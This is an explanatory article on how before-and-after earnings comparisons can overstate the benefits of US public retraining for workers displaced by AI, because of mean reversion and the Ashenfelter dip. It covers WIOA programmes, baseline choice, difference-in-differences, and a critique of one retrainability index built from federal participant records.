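# Mean reversion in wage-recovery measures of retraining for workers displaced by AI

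## Displaced workers, public retraining and how recovery is measured

A displaced worker is someone who lost an established job because the work ended, not because of their own conduct. Governments often offer such workers retraining, and officials and researchers often judge it by comparing workers' earnings before and after. A known weakness of this comparison is that people tend to enter retraining when their earnings are unusually low, and such earnings tend to rise again whether or not the training helped.

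A hypothetical insurance claims processor earns $15,000 a quarter until her employer abolishes her position. Over the next three quarters she earns $6,000, then $2,000, then $1,000, from her last weeks in the old job and some temporary work. She enrols at a public job centre, takes a course in medical billing, and a year later earns $10,500 a quarter in a new job. That is $7,500 more than her average over those three quarters. The rise is very weak evidence that the course helped, because she would probably have found some job without it, and her earnings record doesn't show what that job would have paid.

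### Who counts as displaced

The US government counts displaced workers through a household survey every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines them as people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. About 7.4 million people met that definition between January 2023 and December 2025. Some 3.3 million of them were "long-tenured", with at least three years at the employer, and 44% of this group lost their jobs because the employer abolished their position or shift. A firm that stayed open but gave a team's work to an AI system would probably add to that share, or to the 23% who lost their jobs because there was too little work. The survey has no category for the technology behind an employer's decision.

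Displacement differs from dismissal for poor performance, and the difference affects pay. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Long-Tenured Displaced Workers* (2018) attributes the high cost of displacement for long-tenured workers to job-specific skills that do not transfer to the next job.

US law uses the term "dislocated worker" and defines it differently. Under the main criteria in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, a person must have lost a job through termination or layoff, or have received notice of it; must qualify for unemployment benefits, have used them up, or otherwise show a real work history; and must be unlikely to return to the previous industry or occupation. The term also covers workers from a closing plant, self-employed people whom a local slump has put out of work, some military spouses, and "displaced homemakers" who have lost the family income they depended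 on. The Congressional Research Service's *Dislocated Worker Activities in the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA)* (2020) points out that the cause of the job loss doesn't affect eligibility. A worker displaced by AI can therefore already qualify on the same terms as one whose factory moved abroad.

### What public retraining offers

Retraining is one type of active labour market programme, which helps people find or qualify for work rather than only paying them cash benefits. The United States created a national employment service in 1933, but large-scale federal retraining dates from the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which Congress passed partly out of concern about automation. The programme enrolled 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972, according to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025). The programme was first meant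 to retrain workers displaced by technological change, but most of the money later went to people on low incomes and welfare recipients.

Congress has rewritten the system four times since then, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and the One-Stop Delivery System* (2022) describes. An act of 1973 gave local governments more control and funded public service jobs, which peaked at about 755,000 in 1978. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 ended those jobs and required local areas to spend at least 70% of their funds on training, a minimum that Congress later cut to 50%. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 opened basic services to every adult through "one-stop" centres. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA) replaced it and is now the main US law funding public retraining.

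People who go to a WIOA centre usually get job-search help, such as vacancy listings, a skills assessment and a case manager. Some go on to training. Classroom courses are usually paid for with a voucher, formally an individual training account, which lets the holder choose a course from an approved list. The choice is confusingly wide. Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* cites a count by the economist David Deming and colleagues of some 7,000 eligible providers and 75,000 programmes. In on-the-job training, an employer hires the participant for productive work and teaches the job, and the programme normally refunds up to half the wage to cover the extra cost of teaching and supervision.

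WIOA funds services for adults through two streams. The Dislocated Worker stream serves people who meet the legal definition above. The Adult stream is open to anyone aged 18 or over, with priority for people on low incomes, and many of its participants have little work history. The Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report WIOA Adult PY 2024*, which also covers the Dislocated Worker stream, shows a clear gap between the two groups for July 2024 to June 2025.

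| | Adult stream | Dislocated Worker stream |
|---|---|---|
| People served | 250,160 | 187,108 |
| Low-income | 73% | 33% |
| Aged 45 or over | 24% | 45% |
| Out of work for 27 weeks or more | 17% | 7% |
| Received training | 44% | 20% |
| Median earnings in the second quarter after leaving | $8,754 | $9,897 |

Caution is needed with these numbers because the streams overlap with each other and with other programmes, and because most participants get no training. Of those in the Dislocated Worker stream, 85% were enrolled in more than one stream or programme. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, put the trained share at only about 5% across their WIOA records, which include the much larger general employment service. An average over "WIOA participants" therefore mostly covers people who had help with a job search.

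Workers who lost jobs to foreign trade had a more generous alternative, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), under the Trade Act of 1974. Eligibility depended on the cause of the job loss. A group of workers, or a union, firm or state agency on their behalf, petitioned the Department of Labor, which investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023), TAA paid for qualifying workers' training and, once their unemployment insurance ran out, paid trainees a weekly allowance equal to their last unemployment benefit. Unemployment insurance and the allowance together could last up to 130 weeks.

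TAA also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. If the claims processor had been 50 and had lost her job to trade, she would have received $2,250 of her $4,500 quarterly pay gap until she reached the maximum in the fifth quarter. The Department of Labor has been unable to certify any more workers since 1 July 2022, when the programme's termination clause took effect, and only people who qualified earlier still draw benefits.

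### Two baselines

A wage-recovery measure is any measure of success that compares a participant's earnings after a programme with the same person's earnings at an earlier date. The result depends on which earlier date is used. The entry baseline is what the person earned in the few quarters just before entering the programme. The pre-layoff baseline is what the person earned in the lost job, before the loss began to affect pay or hours. The claims processor, who now earns $10,500 a quarter, shows a gain against the entry baseline but a loss against the pre-layoff baseline.

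| Baseline | Earlier quarterly earnings | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $3,000 | +$7,500 (three and a half times as much) | Success |
| Pre-layoff | $15,000 | −$4,500 (30% less) | Failure |

Both figures are correct. The entry baseline shows how much her earnings have risen since her worst months, and the pre-layoff baseline shows how much of her previous earnings she has recovered.

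Both kinds of measure are in use. Jacobs and Canedy, researchers at the University of Oxford, Google DeepMind and the Forecasting Research Institute, built an index of "retrainability" from federal participant records. Half of its weight rests on the change between a person's average quarterly wage before entry and the average after exit, which makes it a wage-recovery measure with an entry baseline. (The other half tracks whether the new occupation is less routine than the old one.)

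The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, asks displaced workers what they earned in the job they lost. In January 2026 about 49% of the long-tenured workers who had moved from one full-time job to another were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier. Even this stricter test overstates the recovery, because it leaves out people who could find only part-time work and the third of long-tenured displaced workers who had no job.

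The choice of baseline depends partly on whom a programme serves. Many people in the Adult stream never had a steady job to lose, so they may have no pre-layoff baseline. Displaced workers do have one, but an evaluator who looks back only a few quarters can miss it. If the claims processor had enrolled a year after her layoff, her entry baseline would not have reflected the $15,000.

### The programme effect

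The programme effect is the difference between what participants earn and what the same people would have earned without the programme. Suppose the claims processor earns $10,500 a quarter after the course and would have found a job at $10,000 without it. The course then added $500 a quarter. If she would have found a job at $11,000, perhaps because she would have started looking sooner, the course reduced her earnings by $500 a quarter. Her recorded earnings are the same in both cases, and so are the wage-recovery figures from both baselines, so neither figure shows whether the course was worth taking.

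Nobody can observe the same person with and without a programme, so evaluators estimate what participants would have earned without it from the earnings of a comparison group of people who did not get the programme. When a lottery decides who gets in, this group is called a control group, and it differs from the participants at the start only by chance. Without a lottery, evaluators often use matching, which pairs each participant with a non-participant who looks similar in the recorded data. Jacobs explains the drawback with the example of middle-aged men from rural districts. A researcher can find other men of the same age and place who did not retrain, but has no data on the initiative that may have led some to sign up and others not to.

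What the estimate means also depends on the comparison group. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* compares WIOA trainees with similar workers who received only job-search help. This comparison can show what training adds to job-search help, but not the effect of the whole programme compared with no help at all.

A comparison group is necessary because of mean reversion, the tendency of earnings that are unusually low (or high) for a person to move back towards that person's usual level. Low earnings in any one quarter are partly due to temporary problems, such as a layoff, an illness or a cut in hours. Most of these problems end, and earnings then recover. People look for help when things are going badly, so good and bad quarters do not cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, as they roughly would if people entered programmes at random times. The admission rules add to this imbalance.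 The main route into the Dislocated Worker stream requires a job loss. The Adult stream gives priority to people with low incomes, and one way to meet the legal test is to have received public assistance within the past six months. Both streams therefore take people in near a low point, and some rise in earnings is to be expected even if the programme does nothing.

A displaced worker's usual level of earnings may itself have fallen. Suppose the claims processor's skills are now worth $10,000 a quarter to other employers, $5,000 less than her old pay. That $5,000 is a lasting loss. Of her $7,500 rise from the entry baseline, $7,000 is then mean reversion and $500 is the effect of the course. An evaluator who used the entry baseline would overstate the course's effect by a factor of fifteen. One who used the pre-layoff baseline would see a $4,500 shortfall and might conclude that the course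 had failed, when it had helped a little.

### Retraining as an answer to job loss from AI

The distinction has become pressing because retraining is among the most popular responses to possible job loss from AI. Jacobs and Canedy call active labour market programmes "ubiquitous" in proposals for managing technological change, and Brookings, a Washington research institute, lists a "right to retraining" among the policies now emerging in US states. The federal statutes for workforce programmes do not explicitly mention AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026), though the Department of Labor has begun to add it through administrative action. New schemes are likely to rely on the existing system and its ways of measuring results.

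Most of the figures that system publishes have no comparison group. The indicators in the Department of Labor's *PY 2024 Annual Narrative* cover matters such as employment and median earnings after people leave, but none compares participants with similar people who did not take part. In the Dislocated Worker stream, 70.5% of participants had work in the fourth quarter after leaving, while 66.1% of all long-tenured displaced workers had jobs in January 2026. The difference of about four points does not measure the programme's effect, because the two groups differ in how long they had held their old jobs, how long ago they lost them, and whether they had sought help. The programme could have had no effect, or an effect much larger than four points.

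## Why earnings can recover without any help from training

### The fall in earnings before entry

In early 1972 the US Department of Labor asked the economist Orley Ashenfelter to head its Office of Evaluation. One of the most disputed questions in Washington at the time was whether courses under the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 raised trainees' incomes. Ashenfelter (2014) recalls in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor* that the office had data linking the Department's training records to the earnings that Social Security collected for all workers, which was very rare then. The office could therefore follow each trainee's pay before and after the course, and compare it with the pay of a random sample of the overall workforce.

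A 1978 article by Ashenfelter examined people who had begun classroom training in the first three months of 1964. They earned less than the benchmark group both before and after training, so comparing the two groups' pay could not show what the courses did. Comparing trainees' own earnings before and after training was also unreliable. Their earnings had tended to drop sharply just before they enrolled, so the apparent gain depended heavily on which period counted as "before". Economists now call this drop the Ashenfelter dip, and researchers have since found it in many other employment and training programmes, according to Smith's 1996 dissertation summary, *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*.

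The dip distorts a before-and-after comparison more when earnings would have recovered more without training. Bloom and McLaughlin (1982) argued that such a recovery was likely in *CETA Training Programs*, a study for the US Congress of the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA), the 1973 law that replaced the programme Ashenfelter had studied. They split a person's earnings in any year into long-run earning power, the state of the economy, and personal luck, such as a fight with the boss or an employer's bankruptcy. CETA admitted people on the basis of recent income, so it excluded some people with low earning power who had just had a good year and admitted some with higher earning power who had just had a bad one. With average luck in later years, the trainees' earnings should rise as a group even without training, although any one trainee's pay need not recover.

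A rival explanation is that people apply for training because they realise their old earnings will not return. Bloom and McLaughlin accepted that this could describe displaced workers who had lost specialised, well-paid and stable jobs in declining industries. They doubted that it described many CETA participants, who mostly had little work experience or a history of low-paid, unstable jobs. Such people's earnings varied so much from year to year that an applicant could hardly have known whether the latest fall was permanent.

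Bloom and McLaughlin studied 1,608 men and 1,615 women aged 25 or over who entered CETA training between January 1975 and June 1976. They drew a trend through each person's earnings from 1970 to 1973 and measured how far the person had fallen below it in the year before entry. The average shortfall was about $1,200 for men and $400 for women. They had no control group, so they estimated how long the shortfall would have lasted without training from how quickly the effects of earlier good and bad years had faded, both in the participants' own histories and in a comparison group. Those effects had faded quickly, and they concluded that less than $100 of the shortfall would have remained two to three years later.

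Adjusting for the dip removed nearly all of the apparent benefit for men. After training, their earnings returned to roughly the level of the comparison group, where they had been before the dip, and the estimated programme effect was too small to distinguish from zero. An evaluator who used the year before entry as the baseline would have credited training with more than $1,000 a year of recovery that would probably have happened without it. Women had a smaller dip, and their estimated gain of $800 to $1,300 a year (in 1980 dollars) remained after the adjustment.

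The estimate assumes that the setbacks that lead people to seek training fade as fast as ordinary ones, but people whose troubles will last may be keener to apply. A trial can test this assumption because its control group also applied for training. One such trial, the National JTPA Study, covered training under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. Smith reports that the control group's average earnings returned to their level before the dip within six months for adult men, adult women, and young people of both sexes. However, most of these applicants had qualified through low family income or public assistance, and a long-serving employee whose job has disappeared may recover less.

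### Changes in employment status

The dip led researchers, including Ashenfelter and David Card in a 1985 paper, to treat earnings and employment as the main influences on the decision to train. This makes sense, since someone whose pay has just collapsed gives up little income by attending classes.

Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that this account missed the importance of labour force status (whether someone has a job, is looking for one, or is doing neither). They used data from four sites of the JTPA trial on the control group and on eligible people who had not joined the programme. Of the facts they tested about people's recent past, labour force status best predicted who would seek to enter. According to Smith, its pattern over the seven months up to the decision was a better predictor than measures based only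 on earnings or employment, particularly for groups other than adult men.

People who had just become unemployed were the most likely to enter JTPA programmes. Some had come from a job and others from outside the labour force, for example after being at home with children. Among people with jobs, those who had recently started work were more likely to enter than those who had been in work for longer. JTPA centres offered job-search help and placement as well as courses, which would attract people who wanted a job soon. Heckman and Smith concluded that training programmes often function as a form of job search.

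Earnings records don't show whether someone is looking for work. Suppose two women have each earned nothing for a year. One is caring for a child and isn't looking for work, while the other began looking last month. The second is more likely to go to a training centre, and also more likely to have a job by the summer whether or not she gets a place. Her earnings don't dip before the programme because they were already zero. An evaluator who matched the two women on past earnings would credit the programme with the results of a job search the second woman had already started.

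### A model of the recovery

A simple model gives the size of the rise to expect from mean reversion. Suppose a warehouse packer usually earns $8,000 a quarter. Her employer cuts her shifts, so she earns $5,000 that quarter, and she enrols in a course that turns out to be useless.

| Symbol | Meaning | The packer |
|---|---|---|
| U | Usual quarterly earnings before the trouble began | $8,000 |
| L | Lasting loss, the part of the fall that does not fade | $0 |
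| d | Temporary shortfall in the quarter of entry | $3,000 |
| ρ (rho) | Share of the temporary shortfall that survives each quarter | 0.7 |
| β (beta) | Programme effect on quarterly earnings | $0 |

In the quarter of entry, a person earns U − L − d. The temporary shortfall d shrinks to ρd after one quarter and to ρᵏd after k quarters. If the programme has taken effect by then, the person earns U − L − ρᵏd + β.

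Subtracting the earnings at entry makes U and L cancel out:

Change from the entry baseline = β + (1 − ρᵏ)d

Subtracting the usual earnings U instead gives the comparison with the lost job, or in the packer's case with her normal pay:

Change from the pre-layoff baseline = β − L − ρᵏd

After four quarters, the packer's remaining shortfall is $720, about 24% (0.7⁴) of the original. Her quarterly earnings have risen from $5,000 to $5,900, $6,530, $6,970 and then $7,280. She earns about $2,280, or 46%, more than at the start, although the course did nothing. Comparing her earnings with her usual pay would make the course look harmful, because she is still $720 below it.

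The same formulas reproduce the claims processor's gain of $7,500 and loss of $4,500, if her temporary shortfall had faded completely after a year.

The smooth path describes a group better than a person. One worker may go from nothing to full pay in a single quarter while another stays out of work for a year, and ρ summarises how the average moves. The result is fairly sensitive to ρ, since the packer's earnings would rise by about $2,810 in a year with ρ at 0.5 and by about $1,030 with ρ at 0.9.

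The evidence on low-income trainees suggests that 0.7 is not too low a value for ρ, the share of an earnings dip that remains from one quarter to the next. Bloom and McLaughlin estimated that, for men, less than $100 of a $1,200 dip remained after two years, which implies a ρ below about 0.73. If the same recovery took three years, the limit would be about 0.81. A ρ of 0.7 would leave about half of the dip after six months, and the JTPA control group seems to have recovered faster than that. None of these figures is an estimate for displaced workers.

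For them, the division of the fall between L and d matters a great deal. Suppose that $2,000 of the packer's $3,000 fall is permanent, perhaps because the warehouse has closed and other employers pay less for her experience. Only the remaining $1,000 can fade, so even if the course had no effect, her earnings would rise by about $760 over the year instead of $2,280. An entry baseline therefore overstates the programme's effect less when more of the fall is permanent.

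Now suppose that her course was excellent and added $1,520 a quarter. Her earnings would again have risen by $2,280 after a year, to $7,280, the same as for the packer who had a temporary setback and a useless course. The two workers look identical from either baseline. Reporting both measures together doesn't help, because the gap between them is always L + d, the full $3,000 fall, which the evaluator knew before the course began. The path of earnings between entry and follow-up might help distinguish the two cases, but a course's effect can also build up gradually and so resemble a fading shortfall.

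A longer follow-up changes the errors without removing them. As k grows, ρᵏ approaches zero and the entry-baseline measure approaches β + d, which overstates the programme's effect by the entire temporary shortfall. The pre-layoff measure approaches β − L, which understates the effect by the worker's lasting loss and is correct only for workers who have none.

### Other rises that look like mean reversion

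Some increases in measured earnings have causes other than mean reversion and need different corrections. The most familiar of these causes is ordinary pay growth. A 20-year-old whose pay rises by $150 every quarter will earn $600 more per quarter after a year, even without a drop in earnings before the course. Mean reversion only returns earnings to their usual level, while growth raises them above it.

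In the JTPA trial, the control group's average earnings recovered from the dip and then, for every group except adult men, kept rising above their earlier level, according to Smith. Age may explain this growth among the young people, but for adult women a likelier reason is that many were returning to work or increasing their hours. A baseline from before the dip would remove the mean reversion from these groups' results but not the growth.

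A given dollar gain is also a larger percentage of low pay. An extra $1,000 a quarter is a 50% rise for someone who earns $2,000 and a 10% rise for someone who earns $10,000, even if both had steady earnings for years. Averaging these percentages can be misleading. If one participant goes from $500 to $5,000 and another stays at $10,000, the average gain is 450%, although their combined earnings rose by only 43%. Measuring the change in dollars avoids this problem but doesn't remove mean reversion, which also affects dollar changes.

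Some large gains among low earners do come from training. Bloom and McLaughlin found that the CETA participants with the least work experience gained the most from training, even after the adjustments for their earlier trends and for the dip. Big improvements at the bottom may reflect a real programme effect, mean reversion or the arithmetic of percentages, and probably reflect some mixture.

The average can also rise because people without work drop out of the calculation. In a group of ten participants, six might earn $6,000 a quarter both before and after the programme, while the other four earn $3,500 before it and nothing afterwards. The average was $5,000 at the start, and it is $6,000 among those who have jobs at the end. This looks like a gain of $1,000, although nobody's pay went up and four people lost all of theirs. Counting the four as zeros gives the true average of $3,600, a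 fall of $1,400. Comparing only the six who worked throughout correctly shows no change for them, but leaves out the other four. None of these results comes from mean reversion, because no one's earnings moved towards a usual level.

### When a comparison group removes the distortion

Ashenfelter's office accounted for changes in the wider economy by taking the change in trainees' earnings from before to after the programme and subtracting the change in the benchmark group's earnings over the same period. This is the origin of "difference-in-differences", now one of the most widely used methods in economics. Ashenfelter recalls that he meant it as a transparent way to show the results of a complicated analysis, and that it appealed to a Washington official because it needed little explanation.

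The subtraction removes any constant gap in pay between the groups, and any change that affects both equally, such as inflation or a recession. It removes mean reversion only if the comparison group has as much of it. Write d₁ for the participants' temporary shortfall in the base quarter, which is the quarter that serves as "before", and d₀ for the comparison group's. If both shortfalls fade at the same rate and both groups' pay otherwise grows equally, difference-in-differences from the entry baseline gives

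β + (1 − ρᵏ)(d₁ − d₀)

The estimate is right when the two groups' average shortfalls are equal. A random sample of workers has almost no average shortfall, so d₀ is close to zero and nearly all of the distortion remains. People who lost similar jobs in the same month as the participants would be a far better comparison group if their prospects were also similar. Economists call this general requirement "parallel trends", meaning that without the programme the two groups' average earnings would have changed by the same amount. Card (2022), in *Design-Based Research in Empirical Microeconomics*, credits Ashenfelter with identifying it in 1974.

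Limiting the comparison group to people who qualify for the programme is not enough to remove the bias. Smith describes a test of difference-in-differences against the results of the JTPA trial, using two comparison groups of people eligible for JTPA, one from four of the trial's own sites and the other from a national household survey. The local group generally gave estimates closer to the trial's, but the estimates from both groups differed substantially from the trial's and tended to be too high. The main reason was that the control group's earnings grew after the dip, while most parts of the comparison groups showed no such growth. The dip was also missing from most parts of the comparison groups, and the estimates changed considerably when the researchers chose different "before" and "after" periods.

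The way a survey asks about pay can also hide a dip. JTPA was open to people whose family income had been low over the past six months, so eligible adults might be expected to show a recent fall in earnings whether or not they applied. Smith found such a fall in a later round of the national survey but not among the eligible people at the trial sites. The national survey asked about earnings month by month. The trial-site survey mostly asked for a rate of pay and typical hours for each job, which missed unpaid absences, lost overtime and temporary layoffs. When Smith averaged the national data over each job or spell of employment to match, the dip disappeared. Two groups can therefore seem to have different earnings histories only because they were asked different questions.

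The choice of base quarter can completely change a programme's estimated effect. Suppose that workers like the packer enter a useless programme because their earnings that quarter are low, while a comparison group earns a steady $8,000 a quarter. Someone whose earnings are low this quarter probably had somewhat low earnings last quarter too, so the group's average shortfall grows before entry at the same rate as it shrinks afterwards. Because the comparison group's earnings never change, the apparent effect equals the change in participants' earnings.

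| Base quarter | Participants' earnings in that quarter | Apparent effect 4 quarters after entry | Apparent effect 8 quarters after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of entry | $5,000 | +$2,280 | +$2,830 |
| 2 quarters before | $6,530 | +$750 | +$1,300 |
| 4 quarters before | $7,280 | $0 | +$550 |
| 8 quarters before | $7,830 | −$550 | $0 |

The true effect is zero in every cell, but recent base quarters make the programme look good and distant ones can make it look bad. The error cancels only when the base quarter is as far before entry as the follow-up is after it, and only because the dip is symmetrical, which the dip around a layoff usually isn't. If the participants had earned a full $8,000 until their jobs ended shortly before entry, a base quarter one year before entry would give a loss of $720 at the one-year follow-up instead of zero. Any lasting loss would make the result worse,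 unless the comparison group had suffered the same loss.

More elaborate versions of difference-in-differences have the same problem. In *Further Education During Unemployment*, Leung and Pei (2023) studied unemployed workers in Ohio, some of whom enrolled in a college or technical centre. They considered a fixed-effects model, which generalises difference-in-differences by comparing each person's earnings with that person's own average over time. They concluded that the results would be biased, because the earnings of those who enrolled and those who did not had already been moving differently before enrolment.

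Adjusting the model until the earlier trends agree may not fix the problem. When Leung and Pei (2020) tested this in a previous version of the study, using data from the JTPA trial, where they knew the true effect, the adjustments that reduced the difference in earlier trends made the estimate less accurate. A plausible reason is that a trend line fitted through a dip slopes downwards. The model then predicts that earnings would have kept falling without the programme, so it counts an ordinary recovery as an even larger effect of the programme. Bloom and McLaughlin had avoided this problem by leaving the year before entry out of their trends.

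Better information about who enters training helps. Heckman and Smith used recent changes in labour force status, among other things, to estimate each person's chance of taking part, and then compared people with similar chances. This greatly reduced the bias in their estimates, including those from a modified form of difference-in-differences. They could measure the improvement only because they had a trial to compare with. Ashenfelter had decided by 1974 that random assignment was the only transparent and credible solution, and remembers the proposal as very controversial at the time. Robert LaLonde's 1986 test of the alternatives strengthened the case for it. Card says it was very hard to tell which method had given the best answer without looking at the real control group.

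## Before-and-after earnings of federal programme participants

Much of the evidence on today's US programmes comes from participant records that have no control group. Jacobs and Canedy analysed about 23 million completed periods of WIOA participation between 2017 and 2023. When participants' outcomes improved, it was usually because their earnings rose and seldom because they moved into less routine work. In their abstract, they describe the earnings gains as "possibly" due to mean reversion, which they call "catch-up". Their baseline is taken at programme entry, so mean reversion could easily affect the results, but the records contain too little history to show what anyone usually earned.

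### What the records contain

State agencies send the U.S. Department of Labor a record for each period of participation. A guide to the department's *PY 2025 Q3 WIOA Performance Records Public Use File* (2026) lists seven earnings figures per person, for the three quarters before the quarter of entry and the four after the quarter of exit. Each figure is total earnings in the quarter, not a rate of pay. Someone laid off halfway through a quarter therefore seems to have taken a 50% pay cut, and then seems to get a large pay rise on finding an identical job.

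Occupation data have larger gaps. States supply occupation codes only if they have them, and the public file blurs or removes codes that fewer than three people in a local area share. Only about 1% of the records that Jacobs and Canedy used have the data needed to compare a person's occupation and earnings before and after the programme, compared with about 48% for industry and earnings.

Only 1.08 million of the periods (4.5%) involved training, because 19.1 million of them were in the general employment service, known as Wagner-Peyser. The share did not exceed 6.1% in any year. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs*, Wagner-Peyser served 2.56 million people in the year to June 2025, while the Adult and Dislocated Worker streams together had about 147,000 trainees. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that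 in ten states at least 80% of Adult participants received training, compared with well under half nationwide. Trainees in those ten states are probably fairly typical of Adult participants, while trainees elsewhere may be a more select group.

### How the index works

Jacobs and Canedy convert earnings to 2010 dollars and average each person's earnings over the available quarters before entry and after exit. They combine the change in earnings with changes in two measures of routine task intensity, one for routine cognitive work, such as data entry, and one for routine manual work, such as assembly.

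Index = 0.5 × wage change − 0.25 × change in routine cognitive score − 0.25 × change in routine manual score

Jacobs and Canedy rescale each part of the score so that its full range equals 1. A score of zero means no overall change, and any score above zero counts as a positive outcome, however small. They chose routine scores that measure exposure to older computer technology because that was the automation workers had faced in the period. They warn that moving into less routine work could increase a person's exposure to AI.

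Before comparing earnings, they apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves almost exactly like a logarithm for amounts above a few dollars but also accepts zero:

asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))

The change in this measure depends on the ratio of later to earlier earnings, so the same dollar gain produces a larger change when earlier earnings are low.

| | Quarterly earnings before | Quarterly earnings after | Dollar gain | Change in asinh |
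|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earner | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | 1.10 |
| Higher earner | $10,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | 0.18 |

The low earner's $2,000 counts six times as much. A rise from zero to $3,000 is a change of 8.70, almost eight times the low earner's.

The small cluster of wage scores near 0.8 probably consists of people with no recorded earnings before entry who then found ordinary jobs. Jacobs and Canedy interpret it as a group who moved into much better-paid occupations. But if the scale runs from zero to, say, $30,000 a quarter, a person who goes from no earnings to about $3,300 also scores 0.8. If the scale started at $100, that score would require earnings to rise nearly a hundredfold. Some people in the cluster were probably recovering from a layoff, but others may have been leaving school or returning from caring for a child. They have a large effect on the average. In the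 sample that Jacobs and Canedy summarise, the median wage score is 0.02 and the mean is 0.11.

Average earnings also depend on how missing quarters are treated. The Department warns users in its guide not to treat blanks as zeros, and Jacobs and Canedy leave missing quarters out of their averages. If a state leaves jobless quarters blank, someone who earned $6,000 in one quarter and nothing in the next two averages $6,000 instead of $2,000, which hides part of the dip before entry. After exit, the same rule makes someone who worked one quarter out of four look like someone who worked all year.

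### Small differences between trainees and others

On the occupation-based index, 61% of trainees had a positive outcome, compared with 58% of participants who received no training. Among people with enough data, 27% stayed in the same occupation and 45% returned to the same industry.

The occupation-based index exists for only 7.6% of trainees and 0.7% of other participants. Jacobs and Canedy reweight these people to resemble all participants in age, race, education, employment status and several other traits, but they don't list state among them. This matters because Mississippi could supply the necessary data for 24% of its participants, while most states could do so for under 2%. By those figures, Mississippi accounts for more than a third of the sample before weighting.

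A second version of the index uses the average routine scores of each person's industry and covers 44% of trainees and 48% of others. Industry averages predict the scores of individual jobs very poorly: changes in them explain only 1% to 3% of the variation in the occupation scores. But the wage part of the index doesn't rely on this approximation, so the larger sample is the better evidence on earnings.

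| Group | Positive outcomes, occupation-based | Mean wage score | Positive outcomes, industry-based | Mean wage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received training | 61% | 0.17 | 58% | 0.04 |
| No training | 58% | 0.10 | 48% | −0.02 |
| Low-income | 63% | 0.16 | 51% | 0.00 |
| Not low-income | 56% | 0.08 | 47% | −0.02 |
| Adult stream | 66% | 0.20 | 54% | 0.02 |
| Dislocated Worker stream | 49% | 0.06 | 45% | −0.02 |
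| Unemployed at entry | 57% | 0.11 | 47% | −0.02 |
| Employed at entry | 61% | 0.08 | 54% | 0.01 |
| Employed, with notice of termination | 49% | 0.03 | 47% | −0.02 |

The wage gains shrink or disappear in the larger sample. Among participants who received no training, the average wage score is slightly negative. Mean reversion may still have raised their earnings, but by less than other factors lowered them.

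Both samples probably make outcomes look better than they were, because they exclude people with no recorded earnings after leaving the programme. A few recorded zeros seem to have stayed in, since the lowest wage score is −0.89. In the Department of Labor's figures for the year to June 2025, about 33% of Wagner-Peyser participants and 31% of Dislocated Worker participants had no job in the second quarter after leaving, which gives a rough idea of how many people could be missing. The index excludes a smaller share, because earnings in any of four quarters are enough for inclusion. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that the omission may also exaggerate catch-up. A low earner who finds work adds a large gain to the average, while one who never finds work may not appear in it.

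The results on routine work need a correction. The formula subtracts the routine scores, and each score is the later job's value minus the earlier job's, so a positive change means more routine work. jcanedy's *Retrainability Index*, a repository with the project's code, has the same minus signs. Yet parts of the paper describe positive changes as improvements, including the trainees' average changes of 0.02 in routine cognitive work and 0.06 in routine manual work. The published averages confirm which reading is right. With the minus signs, the trainees' index should be

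0.5 × 0.17 − 0.25 × 0.02 − 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.065

which is consistent with the 0.06 that Jacobs and Canedy report. Plus signs would give about 0.105. Trainees therefore moved, on average, into slightly more routine work, especially manual work. Truck driving may be part of the reason, as it was the most common occupation after training and accounted for 16% of trainees' jobs. The correction strengthens Jacobs and Canedy's conclusion that WIOA rarely moved people into work that was harder to automate.

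Changes of occupation also complicate the interpretation of the gains. Many trainees had previously been cashiers or customer service representatives, and the share working in truck transportation rose from about 1% to 6%. Truck driving and nursing, another common destination, generally require a licence. Mean reversion could explain a cashier's return to a cashier's usual pay, but not a move into licensed work. The course probably qualified at least some trainees for jobs they could not otherwise have taken, although the records can't show whether those jobs paid more than the alternatives.

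### The evidence for catch-up

Jacobs and Canedy begin their argument with trainees' earnings before entry, which were roughly half those of other participants. In 2023 the gap was about $2,592 a quarter, which implies that trainees earned around $2,600 and the others around $5,200. Trainees' earnings then rose more than those of other participants. Jacobs and Canedy interpret this pattern as a "classic Ashenfelter dip" followed by a recovery.

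Trainees' low earnings may have been long-standing rather than a temporary dip. About 63% of trainees had low incomes, compared with 20% of others, and more than half of trainees came through the Adult stream, which gives priority to people on low incomes. Many may have earned $2,600 a quarter for years, in which case mean reversion would not raise their pay above that. To identify a dip, an evaluator needs earnings from well before it began, but the records go back only three quarters. Separate figures for those quarters could still have helped, because falling earnings would suggest a recent setback and flat earnings a long-standing problem, but Jacobs and Canedy reported only the average.

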